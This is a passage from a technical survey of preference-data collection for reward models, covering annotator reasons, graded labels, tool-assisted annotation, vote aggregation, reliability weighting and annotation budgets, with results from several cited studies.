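Annotators also explained each preference, in about four sentences on average. Training on these reasons didn't help. A model trained to write a reason before naming the winner scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while one trained only to name the winner scored 90.0. The reasons were more useful for checking what the labels meant. A language model classified 61.4% of them as discussing correctness and only 5.9% as discussing style, such as friendliness or persuasiveness. Some annotators wrote that the responses were equally good, although the form had made them choose.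 Wang and colleagues lost this evidence of ties when they dropped reasons that lacked a verdict.

### Graded labels

Developers often collect the strength of a preference and then throw it away. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta recorded four levels of preference strength for Llama 3, then merged the top two and discarded the pairs with weaker preferences.

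Liu, Pan and colleagues propose keeping every label and giving it a numerical meaning. Each label becomes a number $Z$, the share of people who would prefer response $y_1$ to response $y_2$. Annotators would read in their guidelines that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that response. The reward model then minimises

$$-Z \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1 - Z) \log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

where $\Delta$ is now the score of $y_1$ minus the score of $y_2$. With $Z = 1$, this is the ordinary loss, which keeps falling as the gap widens. With $Z = 0.75$, it is lowest at a gap of $\log 3$, or about 1.1, and with $Z = 0.5$, a tie, it is lowest at zero. Unlike the Rao–Kupper and Davidson formulas, it has no extra parameter for how common ties are.

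The test used simulated labels. A large reward model supplied the probability that $y_1$ was better, and labels were drawn so that their average equalled that probability. For a probability of 0.7, 70% of the binary labels were 1 and the rest were 0. The five-level labels could be 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 or 1, and for the same probability two-thirds of them were 0.8 and the rest were 0.5. The table shows how often small reward models trained on these labels picked the right winner on RewardBench.

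| Labels | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| The exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding a middle option. On new pairs from the training dataset, the number of levels made less than one point of difference.

In another test, Liu, Pan and colleagues kept the number of pairs fixed and made 25%, 50% or 75% of them ties. RewardBench accuracy rose or fell by less than two points. It dropped below 50% only when every pair was a tie. A developer can therefore include a large share of ties without ruining a reward model.

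The simulation guaranteed that labels were right on average, but real annotators may not know what 75% of people would prefer, and their errors may not cancel out. The scale also measures how many people would prefer a response, not how much the difference matters.

### Whom to ask

Liu, Zeng and colleagues tested what annotators need to judge well. Language models wrote notes on each pair, covering the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, what the user seemed to want and how to judge the responses. Annotators could also use search engines and language models. They had to search the web to check facts and have a language model run any code, but they made the final judgement themselves.

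They then labelled a set of these human-checked pairs again by several methods and measured agreement with the original labels:

| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People alone, without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Models and people | 87% | 77% |
| Models and people, with retrieved examples | 93% | 84% |

The retrieved examples were similar pairs that people had already labelled. Adding them produced the highest agreement, but the original labels are human judgements, so the table measures consistency with one group of annotators rather than accuracy. The comparison also favours the combined methods, because the original annotators had used language models and the people working alone could not. The retrieved examples also came from the same pool of labels, so a method could score well by copying that group's habits, especially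 on subjective pairs.

Training reward models on the labels gives a more independent test. The starting reward model averaged 71.0 across several benchmarks. Training it on labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the average to 71.4. The average reached 72.1 when annotators also had the notes, and 74.2 when they had both the notes and outside tools. Annotators labelled a different set of pairs under each condition, and training on these sets before relabelling had given scores up to 0.6 points apart. The 0.4-point gain from unaided labels could therefore be chance, but the 3.2-point gain with notes and tools probably isn't.

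This seems to conflict with the Google DeepMind experiments, in which showing people a fact-checker's verdict brought no clear overall gain. The results may differ because people used the help differently. Liu, Zeng and colleagues required their annotators to look for evidence and forbade them to rely fully on a model, though they didn't test the effect of that rule separately.

Trained annotators could not settle some pairs, even with tools and notes. Sometimes the user's request was vague and both responses asked for clarification in different words. Other times the choice depended on a slight difference in tone, or on how informative or cautious a response should be. The project prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded any pair the annotator could not decide. Liu, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their guidelines promote consistency at the risk of missing minority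 preferences. They also report that reward models trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn superficial patterns such as formatting, but they had not studied this enough to include the results.

### How many judgements to collect

Three to five people judged each pair in HelpSteer2-Preference, and they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.49). Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgements for each pair and averaged them. They removed the 10% of pairs where these three were more than two points apart, and another 22% where the average rounded to zero. The remaining 7,118 pairs had a kappa of 0.88.

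Agreement rose because the procedure kept only the three most similar scores for each pair before measuring agreement. Suppose positive scores favour the second response, and five annotators give 2, 2, 2, −2 and −2. The procedure keeps the three 2s, so a three-to-two split enters the dataset as a unanimous "better". If three annotators give −1, −1 and 1, the average rounds to zero and the procedure drops the pair. The method can therefore keep a pair that sharply divides annotators and drop one on which they differ only slightly.

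Removing pairs with widely spread judgements improved the score on RewardBench. Wang and colleagues' best setup scored 93.7. The score fell to 92.7 when they kept those pairs, and to 92.3 when they also averaged all the judgements instead of the closest three. But every pair on RewardBench has a designated winner, so the test can't be used to tell whether a reward model reflects real disagreement.

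A finer scale may reduce the number of people needed. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) asked 39 people in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable they were discussing politics with relatives. The researchers used some people's answers to predict the distribution of answers in the rest of the group, either by averaging them or with a model trained on earlier questions.

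With yes-or-no answers, the learned model needed almost as many people as averaging did. With five-point answers it needed about 44% fewer, and with 11-point answers about 54% fewer. Finer answers contain information that averaging discards. If 60% of people approve of an abortion policy and 60% approve of a traffic policy, opinions on abortion may be split between extremes while opinions on traffic cluster near the middle. Kagrecha and colleagues derived the simpler answers from the 11-point ones, and participants did not compare model responses, so the exact savings may not carry over to preference datasets.

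### What to do with unclear pairs

A developer can remove an unclear pair, give it less weight or keep every individual vote. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) combines removal with lower weights. Its method assumes that each pair has one true label, which may be a tie. The method starts with a guess at the true labels, estimates from them how often each annotator is right, and uses those estimates to improve the labels. It repeats the last two steps until the results settle.

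The method then removes the pairs it considers ties. On MultiPref, these made up 29% of the pairs, compared with 12% when every annotator counted equally. Each remaining pair gets the weight

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh\frac{s}{\lambda} + 1\right)$$

where $s$ is 1 if the annotators who chose a winner all agree and 0 if they split evenly, counting reliable annotators more, and $\lambda$ sets how sharply the weight changes. Even an evenly split pair keeps a weight of 0.5.

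If the dataset keeps every vote, a three-to-two split becomes a label of $Z = 0.6$, and the loss for graded labels is lowest at a gap of $\log 1.5$, or about 0.41. The table compares the treatments for five equally reliable annotators and $\lambda = 1$.

| Votes | Removal | Lower weight | Keeping every vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | Keep the pair | 0.88 | No limit to the gap |
| 4–1 | Depends on the cut-off | 0.64 | Gap of 1.39 |
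| 3–2 | Remove the pair | 0.51 | Gap of 0.41 |

When annotators split 3–2 on a pair of responses, giving the majority label a lower weight reduces the pair's influence relative to other pairs, but training still pushes the two responses' scores apart without limit. Keeping the votes allows the reward model to be trained to predict the split instead.

Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MultiPref with parts of their method switched on or off:

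| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, all annotators equal | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| The same, without the least confident labels | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Weights only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Estimated labels, with ties removed | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Estimated labels, ties removed, and weights | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the gain came from estimating the labels and removing ties. When Huang and colleagues used $s$ itself as the weight, which gives an evenly split pair no influence, the AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 38.3% to 35.5%, no better than ordinary DPO. The change also lowered the weight of most other pairs, so the drop isn't clear evidence that disputed pairs are worth keeping. Huang and colleagues attribute it to the weaker training signal. The full method didn't always help. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it scored 77.1% on Arena-Hard, compared with 78.2% for DPO.

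The assumption of one true label suits factual questions better than matters of taste. Suppose most annotators prefer responses that give practical advice to someone who failed an exam, and a few consistently prefer sympathy. The method would treat those few as unreliable and give their labels less weight on every other pair too.

Before removing a pair, a developer should also check whether its label is reversed. Liu, Zeng and colleagues set aside 14 million pairs that failed their automatic checks. Adding pairs from this pool with the winner and loser swapped raised their best reward model's average from 85.8 to 88.6. In a sample, people agreed with 92% of the swapped labels, so most of these pairs had a clear winner and would have been wasted if deleted.

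*When Data is the Algorithm* supports careful removal as well. Its filtered mixture of five datasets, UltraMix, was 30% smaller than the best individual dataset and produced better models on key benchmarks. Filtering by prompt quality alone or by a reward model's scores alone was not enough, so the mixture combined several signals. Since a reward model helped to choose the pairs, some of the deleted pairs may have reflected preferences that conflicted with its scores.

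None of these studies compares all three treatments on the same votes. Storing the individual votes is still the safest choice, because a developer can remove or reweight pairs later but can't recover votes from an average. The votes are more useful if the dataset also identifies the annotators. HelpSteer2 doesn't, so Huang and colleagues had to treat the first judgement listed for every pair as if it came from one person, the second as if it came from another, and so on.

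### A complete record for the clock tower

The record below is for responses A and B to the clock tower prompt. The entries and times are invented, and each time shows how much longer the field makes the annotator's work.

| Field | Entry | Ambiguity it reduces | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | A over B, with A shown first | Which response is better | 60 seconds |
| Strength | Slightly better | Whether the choice was close | 5 seconds |
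| Acceptability | Neither is acceptable | Whether the winner is good enough | 10 seconds |
| Reason | "Invented people are worse than wrong flag colours. Both times are wrong." | Which standard the annotator used | 45 seconds |
| Correction | A with the time changed to 15:26, the extra clock faces removed and the flag colours fixed | What a better answer would contain | 180 seconds |
| Annotator | Number 17 | Whether disagreement follows particular people | None |
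| Repeat judgement | One week later, with B shown first: B slightly better | Whether the preference is stable | 60 seconds |

An annotator's ID number takes no time to record, but it lets someone link all of that person's judgements, so the project has to protect it. Repeat judgements require the project to keep the same annotators available, which is easy to overlook.

The repeat judgement suggests that the annotator has no firm preference between A and B, so their order deserves little weight. The correction is still useful, because the time on the dial doesn't depend on whether invented people are worse than wrong colours. A developer could leave out the comparison of A and B and train the model to prefer the corrected description to A.

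The whole record takes six minutes, while the order alone takes one. Few projects have the time or the need to collect the whole record for every pair.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Liu, Zeng and colleagues suggest one way to divide a budget of \$50,000. They assume that a human label costs \$0.50, a label from a language model guided by human examples costs \$0.05, and an automatic check of an existing label costs \$0.01. A developer could spend half the budget on 50,000 human labels and the other half on 500,000 model labels. They also plan several million automatic checks, but the labels already use up the budget.

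That plan yields many pairs with little detail about each. It suits tasks where a model can learn from a few human examples to judge the rest. Other tasks need more work on each prompt, either to supply missing facts or to find out how people's preferences differ.

Suppose a developer has 100 hours of annotators' time. At 60 seconds per choice, that is enough for one ranking label on each of 6,000 prompts. The table shows plans for two other tasks, describing photographs and replying to someone who has failed an exam, based on the invented times from the record.

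| | Photographs | Failed exam |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 1,200 | 400 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1, plus a second on 200 prompts | 10 |
| Order, strength and acceptability | 29.2 hours | 83.3 hours |
| Corrections | 70.0 hours, from every annotator | None |
| Reasons | None | 10.0 hours, from two annotators per prompt |
| Repeat judgements | 0.8 hours, for 50 judgements | 6.7 hours, for one per prompt |

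For the photographs, most of the budget goes to corrections, since extra votes can't supply a missing fact. The second annotators' checks show how often the first annotators miss an error. If they find many missed errors, the developer should cover fewer prompts and have every correction checked. Written reasons would add little, because the edits already show what was wrong.

For the exam replies, a correction would mostly record how one person would have answered. Ten judgements show whether people disagree, the repeats show whether they are merely unsure, and the reasons may show that some want sympathy and others want advice. Ten votes are still too few to distinguish a 60–40 split from an even one on a single prompt, so the developer would have to look for patterns across many prompts.

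If the savings that Kagrecha and colleagues found for five-point answers carried over to this task, six annotators might replace ten. The same 100 hours would cover 600 prompts instead of 400. The developer would first need a larger group to judge some of the prompts, because the model must be trained on examples of how a small group's answers relate to a large group's.
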